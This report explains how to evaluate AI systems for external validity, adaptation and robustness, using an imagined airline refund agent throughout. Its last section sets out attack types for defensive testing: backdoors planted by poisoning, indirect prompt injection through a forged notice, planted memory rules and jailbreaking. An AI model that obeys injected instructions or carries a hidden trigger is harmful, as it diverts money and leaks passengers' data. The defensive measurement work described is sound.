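Developers usually test a model on a random split. They shuffle one collection of data, train the model on most of it and test it on the rest, so both parts come from the same period, places and equipment. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that both parts can then contain the same artefact, which a model can exploit to do well. A good result is therefore weak evidence of external validity, which is whether a finding still applies to the people, circumstances, periods and workflows involved when the system is used.

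A better design holds out whole groups of data, such as every record from one hospital, one type of device or one group of users. To test how well a system works as time passes, testers can train it on earlier records and test it on later ones. The airline doesn't train the model behind its agent, but its engineers tune the agent's instructions on sample cases. They could tune on cases from January to September and test on cases from October to December, or tune on claims from the website and test on claims from the app.

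Testing on past data can only reveal the effects of changes that the data already contain. Last December's cases may show how the agent handles storms, but not how it will handle a refund law that hasn't passed yet.

### Two mines and nearly three years

In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of design matters. They trained models to locate a person in an underground mine, where satellite navigation does not work. Ore and rock distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each stretch of tunnel, and a smartphone can record the pattern as its owner walks past. In a historic silver mine in Germany, the models had to choose among 95 classes, most of which combined a section of tunnel with a walking direction.

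The study tested the models in four stages of increasing difficulty. The first used a random split of the recordings. The second used a phone that had supplied no training data, and the third used both a new phone and a new person. For the fourth, the researchers returned to the mine 34 months later with a phone that had not been on sale during the original recordings. The person carrying it had supplied no training data, and the researchers did not retrain the models.

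The score was precision, the share of a model's predictions of a given location that were right, averaged over all locations. Across 112 matched model configurations, median precision was 0.992 on the random split, 0.797 with a new phone and 0.532 with a new person. Within configurations, the random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person. Data from a second mine showed the same pattern.

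The random split inflated the results so much partly because the researchers had cut the recordings into overlapping examples. Each example lasted up to 14 seconds, and a new one could begin every fiftieth of a second, so neighbouring examples shared up to 99.86 per cent of their data. Random shuffling therefore put near-copies of most test examples into the training set. An airline would make a similar mistake if it tuned its agent on one message from an email exchange and tested it on the next.

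The random split was also a poor guide to which model to choose. Adding phone-tilt data usually improved results on the random split, but with the most informative magnetic measurements, it worsened results for a new phone or person. Tilt may partly reflect how a particular person holds a phone, which would help a model only when that person is carrying the phone.

After 34 months, the researchers could reach only 42 of the 95 original classes. The best type of input had a median precision of 0.422 on these, compared with 0.656 for a new person in the original recordings and 0.024 for guessing. If they had scored all 95 classes, the result would have been 0.187, an apparent loss of 47 points. About half of that loss would have come from counting places the researchers could not reach. The physical markers were also gone, and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions from plans, so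 some apparent errors came from boundaries that had moved. Platte and colleagues conclude that changes in the magnetic patterns account for at most 23 points of the loss.

Ignoring the missing places would have hidden a different fault. Models using one type of input had a respectable precision of 0.355 on the 42 remaining classes, but 41 per cent of their predictions were for parts of the mine where nobody had walked. The refund agent could fail similarly by offering passengers a type of voucher the airline no longer issues. Testers need to count such outputs separately whenever the set of possible right answers shrinks.

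The evidence on differences between people and changes over time is limited, because only two people carried phones in each mine and the later test consisted of two walks in one mine. The losses may therefore be quite different elsewhere, but the weakness of the random split is well established for these data.

### An acceptable average and an unacceptable model

Training involves chance, for example in a model's starting values, so training the same configuration twice produces two different models. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 77 times. In 34 of the runs, training collapsed and the model predicted the same location every time. The other 43 ranged from poor to fairly good. Average precision was 0.325, far above the chance level of about 0.011, and the configuration passed a standard statistical test on the mean with very high confidence.

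The worst 5 per cent of runs fell below about 0.0003 (the 5 per cent quantile), roughly a thirtieth of chance. Almost none of the models performed near the average, since nearly half were useless and many of the rest were well above it. The researchers therefore recommend approving a configuration only if its 5 per cent quantile exceeds a chosen multiple of chance, such as five or ten.

Estimating a low quantile takes many runs. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, testers need at least 59 runs to treat the lowest result as a 95 per cent lower bound on the 5 per cent quantile. The researchers estimate that this would take 22 hours on one graphics processor for their models, but it would be infeasible for a large language model.

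An organisation that tests the exact model it will install needs this rule less, because it would notice a collapsed model immediately. The rule matters more when a developer tests one model and delivers another, perhaps after routine retraining. A pass mark set as a multiple of chance can also be too low. The main candidate in the later mine test passed at ten times chance with a 5 per cent quantile of 0.39, so most of its location predictions could be wrong. A rescue team would presumably want a pass mark based on how often it can tolerate searching the wrong tunnel.

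### The worst group and deliberate changes to the input

An average over cases can hide a weak group, just as an average over training runs can hide a weak model. With the 90/10 mix, the refund agent is 86.2 per cent accurate overall but only 52 per cent accurate on complex cases. Reporting the worst group also gives the airline a lower limit, because no mix can bring the overall figure below 52 per cent as long as accuracy on each type of case stays the same.

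*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes results for the group on which a system performs worst in its set of tests for decision-support systems, mainly in medicine. The name stands for reliability, inclusivity, sensitivity, equity and deployability.

| Dimension | Main measure | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of decisions that change when testers alter the input without changing its meaning | Under 5% |
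| Inclusivity | Gap in discrimination between the best and worst groups of patients | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of decisions that change when the score needed for a positive decision moves | 10% |
| Equity | How closely risk scores follow a separate measure of medical need | Correlation of at least 0.70 |
| Deployability | Time to process a set of patients | 500 milliseconds |

Discrimination here means how well risk scores, rather than stated confidence, separate patients who have the condition from those who do not. For the first three dimensions, RISED calculates a 95 per cent interval around the result. The system passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive and the testers need more data. Equity does not count towards approval, because its result depends too much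 on which measure of need the testers choose.

A model's robustness to one change does not show how robust it is to another. On records of 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes, small changes to the input altered only 0.04 per cent of one model's decisions, so it passed on reliability. But the gap between its best and worst groups was 0.262, more than five times the limit.

Small groups can exaggerate such a gap, because the worst of several noisy results will look bad partly by chance. In a 2024 US health survey, excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap from 0.328 to 0.221, which was still a clear failure. The airline should report how many cases are in its worst group, and gather more if there are only a handful.

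The reliability test uses perturbations, deliberate changes of a stated size. The paraphrases and renamed data fields in the agent study by Rabanser and colleagues were also perturbations. Bellibatlu and colleagues used 10,000 artificial patient records, adding random noise at two strengths and multiplying patients' ages by 1.05 or 1.06. The stronger noise changed 10.1 per cent of decisions, but rescaling ages changed as few as 2.5 per cent. They repeated the test with three types of model, which discriminated almost equally well (0.955 to 0.963), but the average share of changed decisions ranged from 1.9 to 6.4 per cent. A buyer who saw only ordinary test results would have had no reason to prefer the most stable model.

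The result of a perturbation test depends on which perturbations the testers choose. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe random noise as a baseline and recommend imitating real changes, such as a laboratory switching units. For the refund agent, the obvious changes to test are date formats, currencies and the order of first and last names. The airline could then claim, for example, that the agent settles at least 85 per cent of cases correctly when every date arrives in month-day order. It should check accuracy as well as count changed decisions, because some of the new decisions may correct earlier mistakes.

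RISED also includes a case in which a data source stopped supplying some of the inputs. The 2024 edition of a large US telephone survey dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol, two of the strongest predictors of heart disease. A model trained on the remaining answers had a discrimination of 0.767, compared with 0.836 for one trained on another survey that still asked about blood pressure. Moving the score needed for a positive decision between 0.10 and 0.90 changed up to 64.2 per cent of the first model's decisions. The surveys differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing questions. The 64.2 per cent figure is also extreme, because Bellibatlu and colleagues consider only the range from 0.30 to 0.70 clinically realistic.

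All of these results come from random splits within each set of records. RISED can reveal groups on which a model performs poorly and decisions that are unstable, but in this form it does not test the model on data from a later year or another hospital.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

The best-known medical example of a model performing worse outside its developer's tests is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for hospital records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported discrimination (how well the model separates patients with sepsis from those without) of between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. An independent validation in 2021 covered 38,455 hospital stays.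 According to a summary by Bellibatlu and colleagues, it found discrimination of 0.63, and the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all stays.

Later studies broadly confirmed the result but found large differences between hospitals. The meta-analysis of three studies, covering 922,754 patients or stays, arrived at 0.65, and chance could explain almost none of the variation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have known from the developer's figures where in that range its own result would fall.

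Distribution shift was probably not the only cause. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor and its developers' definition of sepsis may also have contributed. Relying on antibiotic prescriptions is a failure of construct validity as much as of robustness, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection. The model can then score well without giving the doctor any new information.

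Epic released a revised model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. At every site, the revised model had better discrimination than the original on the same patients, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

The model still performed differently across health systems. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system had to investigate every patient who scored at least 14 out of 100, while another had to investigate only those who scored at least 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent. At these thresholds, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to validate the model locally. Similarly, good results from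 another company's refund desk would justify a trial at the airline, but would not justify adopting that company's threshold for skipping human review.

### Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts the rest

Testing a model under every possible change is impossible, so it is useful to predict its accuracy on unfamiliar data from its accuracy on familiar data. This method often identifies which model will do better, but it predicts much less reliably how accurate that model will be.

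An early study showed that even a careful copy of a test can produce a different pass rate. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare models, by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. The researchers did not think years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, because recent gains on the old test should then have been smaller on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. They concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

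Larger changes gave similar results. WILDS, a 2021 benchmark, contains ten datasets with natural shifts between sites, devices or periods. According to Platte and colleagues, its main finding is that tests on familiar data systematically overstate performance. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported strong correlations between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for a wide range of models. These correlations held for variants of ImageNet and for two WILDS datasets, of satellite images and wildlife photographs, but were weaker for a third, of tissue samples, and for some artificial distortions of images.

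Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation negative. They proved a version of this result for simple linear models. Suppose a developer trains a refund model on past decisions, some of them mistaken. The model can reproduce the mistakes by memorising irrelevant details such as flight numbers, which may help it on similar records but mislead it on new flights.

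In the mine study, among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher scores tended to do worse with a new phone or person (rank correlations of −0.56 and −0.65). Near-copies in the test set make this an unusually bad case, but a developer who chose a configuration by its random-split score would have had no warning of this.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes how to check whether models' accuracy on familiar data correlates with their accuracy on unfamiliar data, without knowing the right answers for the unfamiliar data. Testers run pairs of models on both kinds of data and record how often each pair gives the same answer. Across eight datasets, when accuracy on the two kinds of data was strongly correlated, agreement was too, and it followed almost the same line. When the correlation for accuracy was weak, so was the one for agreement. Testers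 can therefore plot agreement and, if the points form a line, use it to estimate accuracy on the unfamiliar data.

The airline could try this with several candidate models on a batch of December claims that staff have not yet settled. This would be an experiment, because the evidence for the method comes from neural networks that classify inputs, not from agents that hold conversations and make payments. The method would be especially risky after a change in the refund rules, because if every model still applied the old deadline, they would agree as often as before while all giving the wrong answer.

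## Measuring how a system adapts while it works

When a rule change makes the refund agent less accurate, the airline needs to know whether the agent will adapt and how many claims it will get wrong first. A robustness test does not measure either. For example, Rabanser and colleagues measured how far agents' success rates fell, but not how the agents recovered.

### Why fixed questions cannot measure adaptation

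In an ordinary benchmark, each question contains everything the model needs, and the model's answer to one question has no effect on the next. The model never gets to see an attempt fail and try again, so the benchmark cannot measure whether it would improve.

Some fixed tests come closer to measuring adaptation. ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so the solver must adapt from one puzzle to the next. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) distinguishes adapting between tasks in this way from adapting within a task, where an agent acts, observes the consequences and reasons from the new evidence. The refund agent has to adapt within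 its task, because it gets no solved examples when a rule changes.

Developers can also train a model until fixed puzzles no longer require much adaptation. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt neither named the benchmark nor explained its colour code. This shows that the model knew the puzzles' format well, but not how much this knowledge raised its score.

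An interactive test gives the system actions to take, feedback on them and rules it must discover, and some tests change the conditions partway through. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the additional abilities these tests measure. For the refund agent, testers could build a simulated booking system, shorten the claim deadline after the hundredth case without telling the agent, and show it which of its decisions staff overturn.

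The testers must also decide when that feedback arrives. An agent that is told of a mistake within a minute can correct itself on the next claim. If auditors find wrong payments only at the end of the month, even an agent that learns quickly will have repeated the mistake thousands of times. A recovery time therefore applies only to the type and delay of feedback used in the test.

### From the drop to the lasting loss

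Suppose the airline changes its refund rules and the agent's accuracy falls from 86 to 60 per cent. As staff send back its mistakes, accuracy rises steadily to 84 per cent over 200 cases and stays there. These figures are also invented. Five measures describe this curve.

| Measure | What testers calculate | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Old accuracy minus accuracy just after the change | 26 points |
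| Time to recover | Cases handled before accuracy reaches a chosen level | 200 cases to reach 84% |
| Total loss | Extra errors made during recovery | 28 errors |
| Final level | Accuracy once it stops improving | 84%, a loss of 2 points |
| Retention | Accuracy on cases under the old conditions, after recovery | Needs a separate test |

The total loss is the shortfall from the old accuracy, added up over the recovery. The shortfall starts at 26 points and shrinks steadily to 2, so it averages 14:

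total loss = 200 × (0.26 + 0.02) / 2 = 200 × 0.14 = 28 extra errors.

At 10,000 cases a month, the agent handles 200 cases in about 14 hours. The two-point loss continues for the other 9,800 cases and causes another 196 errors, seven times as many as the recovery did. A small permanent decline can therefore matter more than a large drop on the first day.

A second agent might fall to 50 per cent and take 1,000 cases to recover, but return to 86 per cent. Its shortfall averages 18 points during recovery, so it makes 180 extra errors over the month, compared with 224 for the first agent. The second agent drops further and takes five times as long to level off, but after about 7,800 cases it has made fewer extra errors in total. If the airline changes its rules every fortnight, the first agent is the better choice.

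The old accuracy is a fair target only if the new rules are no harder than the old ones. To check this, testers can give another copy of the agent the new rules in its instructions from the start. If this copy also reaches only 84 per cent, the first agent has learned as much as could be expected, and the two-point shortfall comes from harder cases.

Retention matters because old conditions rarely disappear at once. For example, tickets sold before the change may keep their original terms. If 1,000 of the month's claims fell under the old rules and the agent's accuracy on them had dropped from 86 to 78 per cent, the agent would make 80 more errors. A test with only new-rule cases would miss this decline.

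Measuring the curve takes many runs, because a single run shows only whether the agent got each case right or wrong. Even if testers group the cases into blocks of 20, the margin of error around an accuracy of 70 per cent is about 20 points either way. They therefore have to repeat the whole sequence, resetting the agent's memory each time, and average the results. They should calculate the margin of error from the differences between runs, because an early discovery affects every later case in the same run.

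The average can also be misleading about how the agent learns. Suppose that in every run the agent works out the new rule at a single moment and jumps from 60 to 84 per cent. If that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 200 cases, the average across runs still rises in a straight line. This would be good news for the airline, since one clear message from staff might trigger the jump at the first case. Testers should look at individual runs as well as the average.

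### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The best-known interactive test of adaptation is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games written for the test. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private, using half to test commercial models and half for a competition.

At each turn, the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and chooses an action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The prompt tells it only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to discover what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from training should help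 little.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. It bases its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games on this, but the average person does much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

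The score compares the number of actions the system takes with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is h actions and the system takes a, then

level score = min(1.15, h / a)².

Squaring penalises trial and error heavily. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level. One that needs ten times as many would get 1 per cent, but the foundation stops a run at five times the human median. The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

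The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, with zero for any level the system doesn't complete. Suppose a system plays a five-level game, matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice the baseline number of actions on levels 2 and 3, and never completes level 4. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15 per cent, although it completed three of the five levels. A second cap prevents high efficiency on a few levels from making up for unfinished ones. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

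Very different behaviour can produce similar totals. A system that finished every level with 1.8 times the baseline number of actions would score about 31 per cent, while one that matched the baseline on the first three of five levels in every game and then got stuck would score 40 per cent. A buyer who cares whether a system eventually finishes the levels should also look at the share it completed.

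ARC-AGI-3 counts a system's actions, which resembles measuring recovery time, but it covers only part of the performance curve. The system starts from nothing, so it has no earlier performance to fall from, and nothing in the game changes until the system acts. The test measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar conditions. It does not measure how the system copes when familiar conditions change, or whether it can still handle the old ones afterwards.

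Scores on the private games used for commercial models rose quickly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the March release, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent, a figure quoted on the blog of Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for the new model.

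### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra on the same games with a second harness that let it remember more, and the model scored 99.9 per cent.

The standard harness is the same minimal interface for every provider. The model receives everything it needs to play and decides what to write in the notes it carries from turn to turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and compresses the earlier part of the conversation when the conversation grows too long.

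| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. In the standard harness, it also did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the notes, which carry over to the next turn.

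OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its staff reviewed the games and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and compressing the history raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI stands to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own measurements with GPT-6 Astra support it.

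Comparisons between models can easily mix up the two harnesses. According to TNW, many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score but leaves far more room for improvement.

The gap means that the airline's own software could determine whether the agent learns from experience. If the software starts each claim afresh and discards the agent's earlier reasoning, the agent might work out in the morning that the deadline has changed and have no record of it by the afternoon. The airline should ask a vendor which memory features were used for a published result, check that it would get the same ones, and repeat the test with its own set-up. It should compare models from different companies using scores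 from the standard harness, but the adapter's score is more relevant for estimating what one model can do with its provider's tools.

The adapter is a more effective memory than written notes, but it is harder to inspect. Staff could read an agent's notes and find that it had written down the wrong deadline, but not even ARC Prize can see the reasoning the adapter preserves. An airline that must explain a refused refund may prefer a somewhat weaker agent with readable notes.

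A harness can also raise scores by supplying knowledge about the particular test. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on other games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0 on another. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited only some games.

Strands Agents reports a score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. This is the company's own figure, and such a result is most informative on games the builders have never seen. The foundation can score 100 per cent on the public games with a program that replays human moves, so its official leaderboard excludes scores on those games.

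A system can use few actions and still be expensive to run. At maximum effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, but the score does not measure how much a system computes between actions. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

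The most recent results come from the foundation's 2026 competition, which it announced on 4 December. A press release from the Fields Model Initiative in Austria, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, puts the initiative's team second of 4,923 on ARC-AGI-3, 1.40 points behind the winner and 11.86 ahead of a team from the chip maker NVIDIA. The release gives no absolute scores for the category, so the result cannot be compared with GPT-6 Astra's.

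### Environments that change and agents that remember

A game that waits for the next move gives an agent time to think, but in other tasks the situation can change while the agent works. While the refund agent is looking up a booking, the passenger may accept a voucher on the airline's website or the flight may be reinstated. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, tests agents in simulated consumer applications where such events happen whether or not the agent acts. Some tasks have time limits, so an agent that reasons for too long can fail even if its plan was right. Others add noise or require the agent to work with other agents. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the underlying software, reports that the benchmark has 800 scenarios plus 320 modified versions.

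Gaia2 checks every action that changes something, such as sending an email, as well as the final outcome. For the refund agent, this would catch a payment made to the wrong card and then reversed. Gaia2 also counts how many scenarios an agent solves within each cost limit, which would help an airline decide whether a slower, more expensive agent is worth the money. But success or failure on a whole scenario doesn't show how far performance drops after a change or how long the agent takes to recover, so the airline would have to calculate both from the record of actions.

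Other tests examine what an agent retains from one task to the next. An agent can learn through changes to the model's parameters or to stored information that the model reads later. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compares several designs for stored information, using models such as Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The simplest design keeps the entire history until it no longer fits in the model's context. Another gives the agent a notepad that it rewrites at every turn, choosing what to keep. A third, Mem0, automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. The benchmark averages five runs of every task and can vary the order of the cases between runs, because an agent that gets an instructive case first has an advantage.

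*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses assignments that are closer to office work. More than 50 industry experts wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, covering 89 professional roles. Within each sequence, knowledge from earlier assignments can help with later ones. The agents work with 23,981 real input files and 19 mock applications. The study tested 17 combinations of 4 harnesses and 11 models, which should help separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Another agent grades the work against 16,125 human-written criteria, about 27 per assignment.

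Scores over such a sequence depend on the difficulty of the assignments as well as on learning. They may rise because later assignments are easier, or fall because they are harder, even if the agent is learning. To isolate the effect of memory, testers can run the same sequence with a copy of the agent whose memory they wipe after each assignment. If the agent with memory gets 70 per cent on the fifth assignment and the copy gets 62, memory added eight points on that assignment. The airline could use the same control after a rule change. If the copy without memory recovers just as well, the agent's memory did not cause the recovery.

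Memory can also make an agent worse. If a staff member wrongly overturns one decision and the agent records this as a new rule, it will repeat the mistake until somebody finds the rule. An attacker could also plant such a rule. Testers should therefore include some wrong feedback and measure how much damage it does and how long the damage lasts.

### Do results on games carry over to work?

Ofir Press, who helped create the coding benchmark SWE-bench, objects to tests made up of tasks that people never do at work. According to El Filali and Bedar, he judges a benchmark by whether a system that solved it would make anyone more productive. Fixing real software bugs meets that criterion, unlike moving coloured squares around a grid. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it had already solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. This lends Press's objection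 some support, because the low score did not mean that the model was incapable of difficult work.

The argument for testing with games is that they separate learning from prior knowledge. An agent that quickly masters an unfamiliar accounting program may have learned from its mistakes or read accounting manuals in training. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models' reasoning is tied to how much they know about a subject. If so, a test on a well-documented subject will overestimate how well a model copes with rules that nobody has written about, such as an airline's internal refund procedure.

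Games can also reveal why a system fails, because testers can replay every move. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1 per cent, and identified three recurring errors. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* likewise treats the ARC tests as a diagnostic tool, not a definition of reasoning.

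This is a good argument for using games in research, but it gives a buyer little help in judging an agent. A researcher wants to isolate the ability to learn, while the airline will use the agent's knowledge and ability to learn together, so it has no reason to separate them. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed mechanics and clear goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Scores with the adapter are also near 100 per cent, so the test does little to distinguish between the best systems. The airline would learn more by testing the agent on a simulated month of its own claims and changing a rule partway through.

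That simulation should also penalize the agent realistically for exploring. In ARC-AGI-3, a pointless move lowers the score slightly, and the player can often undo it. But a refund agent that makes a doubtful payment to learn whether the rules allow it has already sent the money, so the test should count that payment as an error and give the agent credit for asking a staff member first.

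## Measuring how often attacks succeed

If the refund agent rejects a forged notice, the fraudster can learn from the failure, change the notice and try again, which takes only a few minutes. The airline therefore needs to know how often attacks succeed and how that depends on the number of attempts.

### Kinds of attack

NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and the defences against them. It released a draft of the latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft uses "SI", short for super intelligence, for what most sources call AI. A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use this term, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life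 when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents, which now have their own index.

The draft builds on the March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which groups attacks on generative systems mainly by what the attacker wants.

| Aim | What the attacker wants | Example with the refund agent |
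|---|---|---|
| Availability | To stop other people from getting timely, reliable service | Claims that keep the agent so busy that real passengers wait for days |
| Integrity | To make the system serve the attacker's purpose instead of its own | A refund goes to the fraudster's card |
| Privacy | To obtain restricted information about people, training data or the model | The agent reveals another passenger's address |
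| Misuse | To get round the developer's protections against harmful use | Someone uses the refund chat to get help with a scam |

Supply-chain attacks are a fifth group, named for where the attack enters rather than its purpose. In these attacks, someone tampers with a component, such as the model itself, before the airline receives it.

Attackers may also be able to alter the data, the model's parameters or the source code during training, which is known as poisoning. Some poisoning leaves a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern. A test of the finished agent would miss a backdoor unless one of the test cases happened to contain that pattern.

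Once the system is in use, an attacker can write to it directly or place instructions in material it will read. The latter is known as indirect prompt injection. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses "hijacking" for attacks in which an agent takes in data containing malicious instructions. The forged notice is an attempt at hijacking.

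An attacker can use the same point of entry for different aims. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. If the airline tests how the agent handles hostile attachments, it needs to define a successful attack separately for a delayed service, a diverted refund and a leaked address.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design, while a black-box attacker can use only the interface that ordinary users see. The fraudster is a black-box attacker, since he can send messages to the agent but cannot inspect it.

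Some security failures involve no attacker. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* separates the risks of hostile data and insecure models, such as poisoned ones, from the risk that a model takes harmful actions unprompted. An attack success rate does not measure this last risk. If an agent sends money to a stranger because it misread a booking, the error should be counted in the test of output validity.

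The airline cannot replace these tests with a proof of security. Modern cryptography often relies on methods that can be proved secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

### What an attack success rate estimates

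In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. Their main example is jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with a request that its developer wants it to refuse. They point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because it usually describes the share of goals that attackers reach, not the share of attacks that work. For example, an attacker who fails 99 times and then diverts a refund has reached his goal, though only 1 of his 100 attacks worked.

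In their framework, a threat model has three parts, and testers need a practical substitute for each.

| Part | What it specifies | Refund agent | What testers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | Which outcomes count as success | Money reaches a card other than the original one | A grader |
| Goal distribution | Which goals attackers pursue, and how often | Diverting refunds on the kinds of booking that fraudsters target | A list of test goals |
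| Conditions | What the attacker knows, can touch and can spend | One booking reference, control of the message and attachment, one evening | A test with the same limits |

The attack success probability is the chance that an attacker working under these conditions reaches a goal drawn from this distribution. The attack success rate in a test estimates this probability, just as the agent's success rate on 400 refund cases estimates its success rate on all similar cases.

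Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The underlying probabilities must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its probability. They give the example of a medical trial in which more patients survive two years with a new treatment than survive three years with the old one. This doesn't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients take part. Comparing an attacker who has one attempt with an attacker who has hundreds is a similar mistake.

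A precise definition of a successful attack can still be a bad definition. If testers counted every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe, their count would be accurate, but they would learn nothing about safety.

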